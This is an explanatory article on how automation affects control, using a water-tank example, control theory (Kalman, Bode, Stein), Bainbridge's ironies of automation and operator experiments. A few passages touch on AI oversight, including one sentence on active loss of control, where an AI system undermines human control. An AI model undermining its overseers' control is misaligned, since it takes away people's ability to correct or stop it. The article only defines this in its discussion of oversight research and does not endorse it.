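# Does automating a system make it more or less controllable?

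## What controlling an automated system means

Automation means giving a machine a function that a person used to carry out, wholly or in part. Refineries, power grids, financial markets and warehouses depend on it. Companies also increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) models to check what other AI models do and to carry out some of the research into keeping them safe. Firms usually automate a system to control it better, for example to get steadier temperatures, faster trades or fewer empty shelves. Engineers and psychologists have warned for decades that automating a system can also make people lose control of it. Both views can be right, because "control" covers several abilities, and automation can strengthen one while weakening another.

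### The feedback loop

This definition of automation follows the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control in the United States. What counts as automation under this definition changes over time. The electric starter motor counted while drivers could still remember cranking an engine by hand, but now it is considered part of the car.

Most industrial automation works through a feedback loop that measures the system, compares the result with a target, acts to close the gap, and measures again. A thermostat controls the temperature of a house this way. The US Department of Energy's *Process Controls*, a training handbook on instruments and control in nuclear facilities, uses the example of a water tank, which is simple but shows most of what happens in larger systems.

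Suppose the tank drains into a process that needs varying amounts of water. At first a worker stands beside the tank, reads the level off a gauge, compares it with the target and turns a valve on the supply pipe. Then the firm installs an automatic controller. A sensor sends the level to the controller, which compares it with the target, computes how far the supply valve should open, and moves the valve. The worker now watches the level on a screen in a control room, along with readings from many other tanks.

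According to the Department of Energy, control is automated because one person cannot make every correction by hand when there are many readings to watch. It adds that the automatic system needs no help only while the process stays in its normal range, and that the operator must be able to run the process manually if the system fails. But the process usually stays in that range, so the operator who has to take over has rarely run it manually.

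### Degrees of automation

Many arrangements lie between the worker at the valve and a controller that nobody watches. The engineer Thomas Sheridan described ten levels of automation in a scale that the National Research Council reproduces. At the first level, the person does everything. At the fifth, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the sixth, the person has a limited time to veto the action. At the seventh, the computer acts and then informs the person, and at the tenth, it acts and ignores the person.

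A single scale doesn't show which parts of a task are automated, though. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over, each to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation is how much of this work the machine does. The firm could fit the tank with an electronic sensor and an alarm and leave the valve to the worker, which automates only the gathering of information. Or it could fit a motor to the valve and let the worker open and close it with a button, which automates only the carrying out of the action. These designs might be close together on a ten-point scale, but they leave the worker with different jobs.

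A coarser set of terms describes the person's role. A person *in* the loop approves each action, one *on* the loop watches and may step in, and one *out of* the loop has no part in decisions while the system runs. Under US policy, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a weapon that selects and engages targets on its own once activated leaves the human out of the loop, while a weapon whose operator can monitor and halt an engagement has a human on the loop.

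Being in the loop is often impractical, even though it sounds like the safest of these positions. Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a law firm's summary of guidelines for civilian AI, describes it as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle, and notes that in many cases this is neither possible nor necessarily desirable. In the tank example, the controller may adjust its valve every second, and a worker who had to approve each adjustment would do worse than one who turned the valve by hand.

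The terms are also ambiguous until someone specifies which loop they refer to, as *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military uses of AI, points out. The worker at the screen is on the loop that moves the valve. The same worker may be in the loop that sets the target level, if changing it requires the worker's agreement, and out of the loop that decides how much water the plant buys.

### Four abilities

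For comparing a system before and after automation, it helps to divide control into four abilities.

- Holding the target: keeping the system where people want it in spite of disturbances.
- Knowing the state: understanding what the system is doing now and what it will do next.
- Stopping or taking over: halting the system, or running it by hand.
- Changing the goal: giving the system a different target, or a different kind of target.

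Published definitions tend to stress some of these and neglect others. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines control as the ability to exercise oversight over an AI system and to adjust or halt its behaviour if it acts in unwanted ways. This covers knowing the state, stopping and, in part, changing the goal, but a system could meet the definition and still do its job badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines control more broadly, as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting and halting it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, whether or not anyone operates the system directly.

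Applied to the tank, these definitions can give opposite verdicts.

| Ability | Worker at the valve | Automatic controller, worker at a screen |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the target | The level wanders when the worker is tired, busy or slow | Small, steady corrections while the process stays in its normal range |
| Knowing the state | The worker sees the tank itself, but only one tank | The worker sees figures for many tanks, all of them through sensors |
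| Stopping or taking over | The worker's hand is already on the valve | The worker must notice the fault, find the cause, switch to manual and steer with little recent practice |
| Changing the goal | A spoken instruction is enough | A dial changes the level; a different kind of goal may need an engineer |

An example with invented numbers shows how much the third row can matter. Suppose a straight-sided tank has a base of two square metres and a rim half a metre above the target level. The sensor sticks while the level is exactly on target, and soon afterwards the process starts to use 0.1 cubic metres less water per minute. The controller still receives a reading that matches the target, so it leaves the valve where it is. Dividing the excess inflow by the area of the base shows that the level rises by five centimetres a minute, so the tank overflows after ten minutes.

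A worker beside the tank would probably see the rise within a minute or two and close the valve. A worker in the control room sees a level exactly on target until the water reaches the floor, unless a second sensor or a phone call contradicts the screen. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a design standard for US aviation systems, requires automation to alert its users when it fails or degrades. The requirement is sound, but equipment can meet it only if it can detect its own fault, which the equipment here cannot do.

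A takeover, in which a person assumes direct control, requires more than noticing a problem. On one common type of control panel, according to the Department of Energy, the operator should match the manual signal to the automatic one before turning the switch, or the valve may jump. This step is small but easy to forget in an emergency.

Further automation can also make takeover easier. The same handbook describes a panel that does the matching by itself, so the operator can switch at any moment. How useful it is to be able to stop a system depends on whether it stops in a safe state, meaning a condition in which people can leave it without harm. The handbook also describes valves with a spring that closes them if their air supply fails. For the tank, a closed valve is a safe state if the process can do without water for a while. If the water cools something hot, a closed valve is dangerous,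 so engineers choose a spring that opens it.

Automating the tank therefore makes it more controllable in one sense and less in another. Over an ordinary year, the controller keeps the level closer to its target than any worker could. But when something goes wrong, the worker can do less than before, partly from lack of practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge based a well-known argument on this loss of practice in 1983. Which effect matters more depends on how often things go wrong and what the tank holds. Control engineers also use "controllability" in a narrower, mathematical sense, to mean whether the available inputs can steer a system to any chosen state. Replacing the worker with a controller doesn't change the tank's controllability in this sense.

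### Who holds control

Whether anyone can steer a system is a separate question from who steers it. Chin and colleagues treat control as always relative to a particular person or group and to a particular level. In their example, a delivery company sets its drivers' routes, and each driver decides how to drive the truck. The company can still control its deliveries when one driver has lost control of a skidding truck.

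Automation often moves control from one party to another. When a worker operates a tank's valve by hand, the worker decides in practice how full the tank will be. Once the valve is automated, a manager at head office can set the target level for every tank the firm owns. The tanks may be easier to control than ever, but the worker has less say. A regulator may also gain some control, because the sensor produces a new record that an inspector can demand. People who live downhill from the tank cannot set the level themselves, so they exercise whatever control they have through the regulator or the courts.

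Aircraft designers have differed in how much of this authority they keep and how much they leave to pilots. The Airbus A320 has software that keeps the aircraft within set flight limits, and the National Research Council noted that pilots could override it only by turning off certain flight control computers. On the MD-11 and the Boeing 777, the crew could override the equivalent limits directly.

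A person can lose control of a system and still be held responsible for it. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) identifies turning an active controller into a passive monitor as a problematic design choice, especially when society still holds that person responsible for the outcome. Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that human control is meaningful only when people understand the system's decisions, can intervene effectively, and can trace who is responsible. In the stuck sensor case, responsibility can be traced to the worker, but the worker doesn't understand the system's decisions and can't intervene effectively.

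### Three industries, and what losing control means in each

Process control is the automation of physical systems such as refineries, power stations and electricity grids. Controllers keep temperatures, pressures, flows and voltages within limits. People have lost control when one of these measurements leaves its safe range and neither the automation nor the crew can bring it back in time. The result may be a spill, an explosion or a blackout.

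In algorithmic trading, programs determine which orders to send to a financial market, at what price and when, often faster than a person could read them. A firm loses control when it cannot stop or correct a program that is sending orders the firm never intended. A whole market can also get out of control if programs react to one another and push prices far from what buyers and sellers consider reasonable.

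Automated logistics covers software that orders stock, directs warehouse machines and staff, and assigns vehicles to routes. Losing control of it is usually slower and less visible. Goods pile up in one place and run out in another, and staff cannot see why, or cannot correct the orders as fast as the software issues them.

*Human In The Loop*, an overview from the engineering society IEEE, describes a pattern that trading programs and vehicles share: full automation is feasible in normal cases, but unusual ones still need human judgment. The time available for that judgment varies by industry. A trader may have seconds, a plant crew minutes or hours, and a stock planner days.

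The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes between passive and active loss of control over AI. In the passive kind, people hand over decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast to oversee, or trust the systems so much that they stop checking them. In the active kind, the AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control. The tank with the stuck sensor fits the passive kind.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

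Theory can show what follows from a system's structure, such as whether a controller has enough different responses for the disturbances it will meet, but not how often real plants meet disturbances the controller can't handle. Experiments with operators are better at isolating causes. Researchers give people the same task with more or less automation, introduce a fault, and compare how quickly participants notice it and how well they recover. But the sessions are short, and participants often expect a fault.

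Years of operating data from plants, markets and warehouses can show how well automated systems hold their targets and how often people step in during ordinary work. But firms seldom automate without changing other things at the same time, so it is hard to attribute the results to automation alone. Accident investigations reconstruct, sometimes second by second, how people lost the ability to understand or stop a system. They give no failure rate, because they don't cover the times when nothing went wrong. The most direct test of whether staff can still take over comes from firms that had to return to manual work, for example after a cyberattack.

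The evidence on AI is much more recent. It consists of accounts of how companies automate oversight and early experiments in automating alignment research, which is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. This evidence can show how well AI models do such work now. How far the older industrial record applies to AI models is a separate question that depends heavily on the active kind of loss of control, which a water-level controller cannot cause.

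## What theory predicts

Control engineers have worked out mathematically what a feedback loop can and cannot do, whether a person or a machine makes the corrections. Psychologists have studied the people who still work with a system after a machine takes over the corrections. Their methods are very different, but their results lead to much the same expectation about automated systems.

### Which states an input can reach

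The narrow engineering sense of controllability comes from the mathematician Rudolf Kalman. A system's state is the smallest set of numbers needed now to predict what the system will do next. For a tank, it is the water level. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, Kalman called a state controllable if some input can bring the system from that state to zero in a finite time, and a system completely controllable if every state is controllable. For a linear system such as the tanks below, complete controllability is equivalent to being able to reach any chosen state.

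Suppose the firm from the earlier example adds a second, identical tank and feeds both from one valve that splits the flow evenly. Each tank drains at a rate proportional to its level. Write x₁ and x₂ for the levels, u for the valve opening, a for the drain rate and b for the effect of the valve:

dx₁/dt = −a·x₁ + b·u

dx₂/dt = −a·x₂ + b·u

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = −a·(x₁ − x₂)

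The valve opening cancels out, so it has no effect on the difference between the two levels. If the levels start equal, they stay equal, and any difference shrinks at a rate set by a. If a is 0.1 per minute, the difference halves about every seven minutes. No controller, human or automatic, can therefore keep one tank at a metre and the other at half a metre.

Engineers can detect this problem with Kalman's test, without solving the equations. For a state of two numbers, they write down the input's direct effect on each level, here (b, b), and then what the system's own dynamics do to that effect, here (−ab, −ab). The system is controllable only if neither pair is a multiple of the other. Here the second pair is −a times the first, so the tanks fail the test. If they drained at 0.1 and 0.2 per minute, the pairs would be (b, b) and (−0.1b, −0.2b), and the tanks would pass. Friedland's textbook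 chapter *Controllability and Observability* describes the same effect in a symmetrical electrical circuit. Changing one component breaks the symmetry and restores controllability, but control remains difficult as long as the circuit is nearly symmetrical.

A system that passes the test may still be hard to run. With drain rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the right sequence of valve movements can briefly bring the tanks to any pair of levels, but a fixed valve position can hold them only at levels where the first tank is twice as full as the second. The test also doesn't account for the limit on how far a valve can open. A separate valve for each tank would help far more than a better controller.

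Automating the valve doesn't change controllability, because the input stays the same. Kalman found one exception, which involves digital controllers that hold their input constant between updates. If the process naturally oscillates and the updates come exactly one full cycle apart, the input's effect in one half of the cycle can cancel its effect in the other.

Kalman also defined a system as observable if the available measurements are enough to work out its state. In Friedland's example, a controller can measure the speed of a moving mass but not its position. It may hold the speed perfectly and never correct an initial error in position. A tank with flow meters on its pipes but no level gauge has the same defect. Neither an attentive worker nor a cleverer program can make up for the missing measurement, so the firm has to buy another sensor.

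### How delay limits correction

Controllability is a yes-or-no property. How well someone can hold a controllable system on target depends heavily on delay.

Take a single tank whose level changes at the rate of the control action plus a disturbance. Let x be the distance of the level from its target, w the disturbance, and T the delay between a change in the level and the response to it. Under proportional control, the correction is a fixed multiple K of the error, and engineers call K the gain. The level then follows

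dx/dt = −K·x(t − T) + w

With a gain of 0.01 per second, an error of one centimetre produces a correction of 0.01 centimetres per second. A higher gain makes the correction stronger, but the correction still responds to an error that is T seconds old. *The shower equation* (Budd, 2021) applies this equation to a bather who finds the water too cold. The bather turns up the hot tap, feels no change because the hotter water is still in the pipe, and turns it up further. Then the water arrives far too hot, and the bather overcorrects in the other direction.

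The level settles only if K times T is below π/2, or about 1.57. At this limit, with no disturbance, the level oscillates with constant amplitude. If x = cos(ωt), the level changes at the rate −ω·sin(ωt), while the correction is −K·cos(ωt − ωT). The two are equal when K = ω and the delay is a quarter of a cycle, so that ωT = π/2 and therefore KT = π/2.

*Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) describes how the level behaves in three ranges of KT. Up to 1/e, about 0.37, the level returns to its target without overshooting. Between 1/e and π/2, it swings around the target, but the swings die away. Above π/2, the swings grow without limit.

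A steady disturbance leaves a lasting error even when the loop is stable. The level settles where the correction cancels the disturbance, at x = w/K, so a lower gain means a larger error. A worker might take 30 seconds to notice a change and turn the valve, while a machine might take half a second. The disturbance is the same as in the stuck sensor example, which raises the level by five centimetres a minute if uncorrected.

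| | Worker, 30-second delay | Machine, half-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Gain at which swings stop dying away | 0.052 per second | 3.1 per second |
| Highest gain without overshoot | 0.012 per second | 0.74 per second |
| Lasting error at that second gain | 6.8 cm | 0.11 cm |

The machine can use 60 times the gain, which makes the lasting error 60 times smaller. Industrial controllers usually reduce the error further, because they also add it up over time and keep correcting until none is left. Delay also limits how quickly they can do this, so the faster controller still has an advantage.

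The machine's advantage shrinks when most of the delay is in the process itself. If water took a minute to travel from the valve to the tank, the total delay would be 90 seconds for the worker and 60.5 for the machine, so the machine could use only about 1.5 times the worker's gain. Stock ordering is like this, since goods may arrive weeks after a firm orders them.

The same arithmetic applies when a worker takes over from the controller. A worker with a 30-second delay who corrected as strongly as the controller, even at its cautious gain of 0.74, would have a KT of about 22, 14 times the limit. Trying to hold the level as steady as operators are used to seeing it would make it swing more and more widely, so the worker has to correct much more gently than the controller did and accept a larger error.

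### Bode's integral

Fast feedback is subject to a further constraint, which the Bell Labs engineer Hendrik Bode discovered. Suppose a disturbance pushes a system back and forth at a frequency ω. The sensitivity, written |S(jω)|, is the size of the resulting swings with feedback divided by their size without it. A sensitivity of 0.1 means that feedback makes the swings ten times smaller, and a sensitivity of 2 means that it doubles them. In symbols S = 1/(1 + L), where L is the combined response of the process and the controller around the loop, and j is the square root of −1. If the process and the controller are each stable on their own, then

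∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0

If they are not, then

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π·Σ Re(pₖ)

Each pₖ stands for one way the system deviates further when nobody corrects it, and its real part, Re(pₖ), is how fast the deviation grows.

The logarithm of the sensitivity, summed over all frequencies, has a fixed total that no controller can change. The logarithm is negative at frequencies where feedback suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. For a stable system the negative and positive parts must cancel, and for an unstable one the positive part must be larger.

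Suppose a controller reduces all disturbances slower than 1 radian per second (about one cycle every six seconds) to a tenth of their size. That contributes −2.3 to the total. If the controller can spread the offsetting amplification evenly between 1 and 5 radians per second, disturbances in that range grow by a factor of 1.8. If the hardware works reliably only up to 2 radians per second, the factor is 10. If deviations would also grow at a rate of 0.5 per second without control, the factor for the wider range rises from 1.8 to 2.6.

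Stein (2003), the printed text of a 1989 lecture, compares a control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) relates the constraint to the difference in speed between the system with feedback and without it.

The result holds for linear systems with one input and one measured output, if the complete loop is stable and its response falls off quickly enough at high frequencies. Lecture notes by Chen give the formula for loops whose response falls off more slowly. The simple tank without delay is such a loop. Its total is −πK/2, so feedback can suppress disturbances at every frequency. But real valves and sensors lag, and any delay in the loop brings the total back to zero. When the gain is close to its limit, the delayed tank most strongly amplifies disturbances that repeat about once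 every four delays, which is every two minutes for the worker and every two seconds for the machine.

Bode's integral applies to human controllers as well. A machine can usually work over a wider range of frequencies than a person, so it can spread the amplification more thinly and push it towards faster disturbances, which may matter less. The danger is that the designer forgets the amplification is there. Stein complained that automated design tools hid it, and that engineers discovered it only when they switched the system on.

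### Systems that only a machine can control

Stein was mainly concerned with systems that are unstable by themselves, such as a broomstick balanced upright on a hand. A shorter stick falls faster when tilted, at a rate of √(g/length), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A person can make useful corrections up to about two cycles per second. Given these figures, Bode's integral implies that the person must amplify disturbances by a factor of at least about 2 for a one-metre stick, 4 for a 30-centimetre stick and 12 for a 10-centimetre stick, which is why people can balance a broom but not a pencil.

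The X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings, was about as unstable at low speeds as a one-foot stick balanced upright. Stein did not think a pilot could fly it for long without automatic help. Its controls could act reliably only up to about 40 radians per second, because above that the airframe flexed and the computers sampled too slowly. Several design teams failed to find a controller that met the normal military safety margins, and Stein used Bode's integral to show why none could. The aircraft flew with an exemption from those margins and completed 374 test flights without incident.

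Automation let people control the X-29, which they could not have flown by hand, but it also meant that they could not take over if the automation failed. If the controller of such an aircraft fails, Stein wrote, "you eject or you die", so the backup has to be automatic too. To survive f failures by majority vote, a system needs 2f + 1 copies of its controller. But copies share design errors, which can make them all fail together. The X-29 therefore carried three digital controllers and three simpler analogue ones with different control laws.

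Stein also stressed that feedback can stabilise an unstable system only within limits, because rudders, valves and control rods can move only so far and so fast. In a simulation based on the X-29, the aircraft responded smoothly to small commands, but slightly larger ones drove the control surfaces to their maximum speed and it went out of control. In 1989 a prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter crashed on landing after oscillations linked to the same kind of limit. Engineers rewrote the control laws, but a second Gripen crashed in 1993 from similar causes before a further redesign fixed the problem.

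Stein reads the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 in the same way. At low power the reactor was unstable, because more steam strengthened the reaction, which produced more steam. Before a test, the crew kept it running at low power with six to eight control rods inserted, although the rules required at least 30. The automatic power control barely kept the output steady. When the crew cut the steam to a turbine for the test, the controller drove in the available rods at full speed, but they were too slow. The crew had also switched off the automatic shutdown circuits, which Stein judged would have acted in time. Chernobyl is therefore an argument for automatic protection as much as against relying on automatic control.

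### Bainbridge's argument

The calculations so far treat a person only as a slow controller. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considers what happens to that person's abilities once the task is automated.

Her argument starts with a designer who regards operators as unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer automates whatever they can specify and leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of the remaining tasks. The operator has to watch the machine most of the time and take over when something goes wrong, and both tasks are harder than they look.

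Taking over requires manual skill, which decays without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while beginners made it oscillate around the target. She writes that people who don't practice first lose their fine sense of gain and timing, the K and T of the tank equation. A former expert who has spent years watching a screen may therefore make the process oscillate, as a beginner would. The operator then cannot easily tell whether the original fault or the attempt to correct it is causing the oscillation. Taking over also requires more skill than ordinary manual control because it happens when something unusual is going on.

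Diagnosing a fault requires knowing how the plant behaves. Operators learn this by controlling the plant and seeing the results, and they recall it easily only if they use it often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the early 1980s depended on operators who had learned by running plants manually, and that the next generation would never have the chance to learn that way.

The operator also needs to know the system's current state, which psychologists usually call situation awareness. Bainbridge pointed out that this knowledge takes time to build. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act within a minute of an alarm doesn't have that time and must decide on very little information.

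Vigilance experiments since the 1940s have shown that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. The designer therefore has to add an automatic alarm, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators log readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

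Even a fully attentive operator may be unable to check the machine's decisions. A firm installs a computer because it decides faster than a person, using more variables and more precise criteria. For the same reasons, nobody can confirm in real time that its decisions are correct, and the operator can at most judge whether they look broadly acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor has "an impossible task", because if the firm automated when human judgment was not good enough, that judgment is a poor standard for checking the result.

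Automatic correction can hide a growing fault. A controller that keeps cancelling a fault's effects also removes the trend that would have revealed it, so the fault may go unnoticed until it is too large to cancel. This is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

She also described the operators' job as boring but responsible, with no chance to acquire the skills that the responsibility requires. At one plant she knew of, operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless a manager was present.

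In a 2017 tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works that cited Bainbridge's paper and judged the problems it described still unresolved. But Bainbridge's evidence is stronger for some steps of her argument than for others. She cited experiments on the limits of vigilance and studies of operators on the difference that practice makes. Her claim about checking decisions rests mainly on reasoning, and it doesn't hold everywhere. A worker can check a tank's controller by looking at the water, without following its calculations. Checking becomes impossible only when a bad result is hard to recognise until it is too late to correct. This could happen in a chemical batch whose proper temperature changes from hour to hour, if the operator has no display of what it should be.

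### What Bainbridge proposed

Bainbridge's remedies depend mostly on how much time there is to act. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut down automatically. If the operator can safely leave the process alone for several minutes, there is time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. For somewhat faster failures, operators can gain time with responses practised until they become automatic, which requires frequent sessions on a realistic simulator.

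Some failures develop within a few seconds and give no warning. Bainbridge used a pressurised water reactor as her example, and called for a reliable automatic response to such failures, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, nobody should build the plant. For the fastest and most dangerous failures, she wanted automation that does not depend on a person at all, so she was not arguing for manual control in general.

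To keep skills alive, she suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that isn't possible. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general problem-solving strategies as well as set responses. In her view, the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the largest investment in training.

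To address the problem of checking, Bainbridge proposed that if people must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed that they can follow, even if this is less efficient. The delay calculation implies that a controller that waited 30 seconds for a worker to follow each correction would be limited to the worker's gain, and the firm would lose most of the benefit of automating. Firms are therefore likely to adopt this remedy only where decisions are slow anyway or mistakes are very expensive.

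### Normal accidents and the reply

Bainbridge wrote about an operator and a machine, while the sociologist Charles Perrow, writing at about the same time, traced accidents to the structure of the whole system. He started from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. As Strauch summarises the theory, some systems are so complex that operators do not know all the ways their parts can interact. If the parts are also tightly coupled, meaning that a change in one quickly affects the others, a small error or a broken component can grow into an accident that neither operators nor designers foresaw. Perrow called such accidents normal because they result from how the system is built, however careful its staff are.

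On Perrow's account, automation can make a system either more or less controllable. An automatic controller can smooth out small disturbances before they spread. But automation also adds components that can interact, and firms often use its speed to run with smaller stocks and thinner safety margins, which tightens the coupling between parts.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, responded to Perrow by studying what they called high-reliability organisations. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and tightly coupled, yet they have far fewer serious accidents than Perrow's theory might lead one to expect. Perrow had argued that tight coupling requires strict central command while complexity requires local discretion, and that these requirements contradict each other. The Berkeley researchers found that carrier crews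 managed both. Crews followed the formal hierarchy in routine work but deferred to whoever knew most about the problem when the pace rose. They also trained constantly, checked one another's work and reported their own mistakes.

This dispute is difficult to settle with accident records. Perrow's theory gives no accident rate, so a decade without an accident is compatible with both sides. The reply also depends on regular practice, which automation can remove. A carrier's deck crew launches and lands aircraft day after day. The operators of a highly automated plant can have the same rules and the same willingness to report mistakes but lack that practice, because they may go months without touching a control.

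Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend the point to ordinary work. They argue that systems function largely because people keep adjusting to conditions that designers failed to imagine. In one of their examples, anaesthetists received a new patient monitor for heart operations. Before each operation, the team went through an elaborate routine of connecting and relabelling channels so that the monitor would show rapid changes in blood pressure. A designer who automated only the official steps of the job would have left this work out.

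### The joint prediction

A slow leak in the tank shows how the engineering and the psychology combine. As the leak grows, the automatic controller opens the supply valve a little further each hour and keeps the level on target. A worker turning the valve by hand would notice that the tank needed more water every hour, but a worker at a screen that shows only the level would not. Eventually the valve is fully open and the controller cannot compensate any further, which is the kind of limit Stein described. The level starts to fall when the leak is at its largest, and the person who has to deal with it is out of practice and does not yet know the cause, as Bainbridge warned.

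Together, the two bodies of theory therefore predict that automation should hold a system closer to its target than people can within its design range, meaning the conditions that engineers built and tested it for. It can also control some systems that people cannot control at all. Outside that range, people should find it harder to understand and recover the system than if they had been running it by hand. Automation's advantage should be greatest where human reaction time makes up most of the delay. The added difficulty for people should be smallest where the automation can reach a safe state by itself or where operators practise often.

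Whether automation reduces total harm also depends on how often the system leaves its design range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manual plant has 20 serious upsets a year and its crew fails to recover from one in 100, so it has an accident every five years on average. If automation cuts the upsets to one a year but the crew now fails to recover from one in ten, the plant has an accident every ten years, even though the crew is ten times as likely to fail in each upset. If the crew instead fails one time in four, the plant has an accident every four years and is more dangerous than the manual one.

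## Experiments with operators

Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments on how people recover when automation fails. Most early experiments compared people working with and without automation. Since the 1990s, more of them have varied how much of the task the machine does, which is more useful to designers deciding how far to automate.

### Taking over after a failure

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published an experiment that much of the later work builds on. Students did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to recommend a choice. Endsley and Kiris varied the program's role, from giving no help to acting alone. In between, it made recommendations, acted once the student agreed, or acted unless the student objected.

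Then the program failed and the participants had to choose for themselves. When they had previously had less control, they took longer to decide and had understood the situation less well. The experiment was too short for anyone to forget how to do the task, so lost skill is an unlikely explanation. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was that people had been watching passively instead of working on the problem.

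A later experiment used a process much like the water tank. Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, had 16 employees of the Idaho National Laboratory run a simulated chemical plant. The participants heated water, mixed it with a chemical and supplied the mixture to two customers, which meant keeping seven levels, temperatures and concentrations within range. They used four versions of the controls:

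- Manual: the participant did everything.
- Intermediate: the computer proposed corrections and the participant confirmed or dismissed them.
- Adaptable: the participant chose which parts of the plant to hand over to the computer.
- Automatic: the computer ran the plant and the participant watched.

Before the trials began, each participant had to run the plant by hand for ten minutes without causing a safety shutdown. They then used each version for 20 minutes a day on four days. In each session the researchers changed the customers' orders twice and introduced two faults, such as a pump that gradually lost flow without explicit warning. Every fault required the participant to step in. The table shows how many seconds per minute at least one reading was out of range.

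| Version | Minute before a change in orders | First minute after production resumed | Minute after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Intermediate | 1.8 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Adaptable | 0.8 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Automatic | 0.2 | 1.0 | 16.7 |

More automation improved results in normal running but worsened them after a fault. After a fault, safety shutdowns were about twice as common in the automatic version (0.13 per fault) as in the manual one (0.06). Everyone practised manual control on each of the four days, so the difference probably comes from what people were paying attention to when the fault began.

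In an ordinary minute, the automatic version kept the plant in range for 5.7 seconds longer than manual control did. In the minute after a fault, it kept the plant in range for 10.9 seconds less, a loss that about two ordinary minutes make up for. By this rough measure, automation came out ahead unless faults arrived more often than about once every three minutes, and faults in real plants are far rarer. But the researchers stopped counting one minute after each fault, and their measure treats a slight drift out of range the same as a reading that nobody can bring back, which does more harm.

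Le Blanc and colleagues had hoped the adaptable version would combine the strengths of the other three. It performed nearly as well as the automatic version in normal operation, but people recovered from faults less well with it than with the intermediate version. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory, with 101 psychology students, had found no difference between these two versions.

### Eighteen experiments combined

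Single experiments of this kind have few participants, and their results often disagree. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues therefore combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis to test what they called the lumberjack effect. This is the hypothesis that more automation helps while it works but does more damage when it fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder, as Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020; DOA stands for degree of automation).

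Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team worked with rankings. For each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result, counting two results as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They calculated Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is +1 if the rankings agree on every pair and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If all the differences in the Idaho table were significant, tau would be +1 for performance before a change in orders and −1 for performance after a fault.

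| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in routine work is the best supported of these results. The drop in workload fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the drop in awareness only just reached it. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, didn't change in four and rose in two. Tau also measures only how consistently one ranking follows the other, so it can't be used to estimate how many extra seconds a crew will need.

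The loss appeared to become steep when automation went beyond gathering or analysing information and also selected an action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The team's explanation was that people who choose actions themselves have to keep the state of the system in mind, which helps them when they suddenly have to work without the machine. On this view, a plant can automate its alarms and diagnoses at fairly low risk, but should be more careful about automating the choice of what to do.

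However, the figure of −0.90 rests on only two of the six experiments, the ones that measured performance after a breakdown, with taus of −0.82 and −1. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran both, and one is reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012). Endsley and Kaber (1999) found the damage at a different point in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. Their 30 participants recovered worse when the machine had taken over carrying out the actions, while awareness tended to rise with the degree of automation. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance*, which tested 12 professional pilots in a simulator, gives some support for leaving the decision to people. The pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept the final decision to release a weapon than when the computer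 handled the whole attack.

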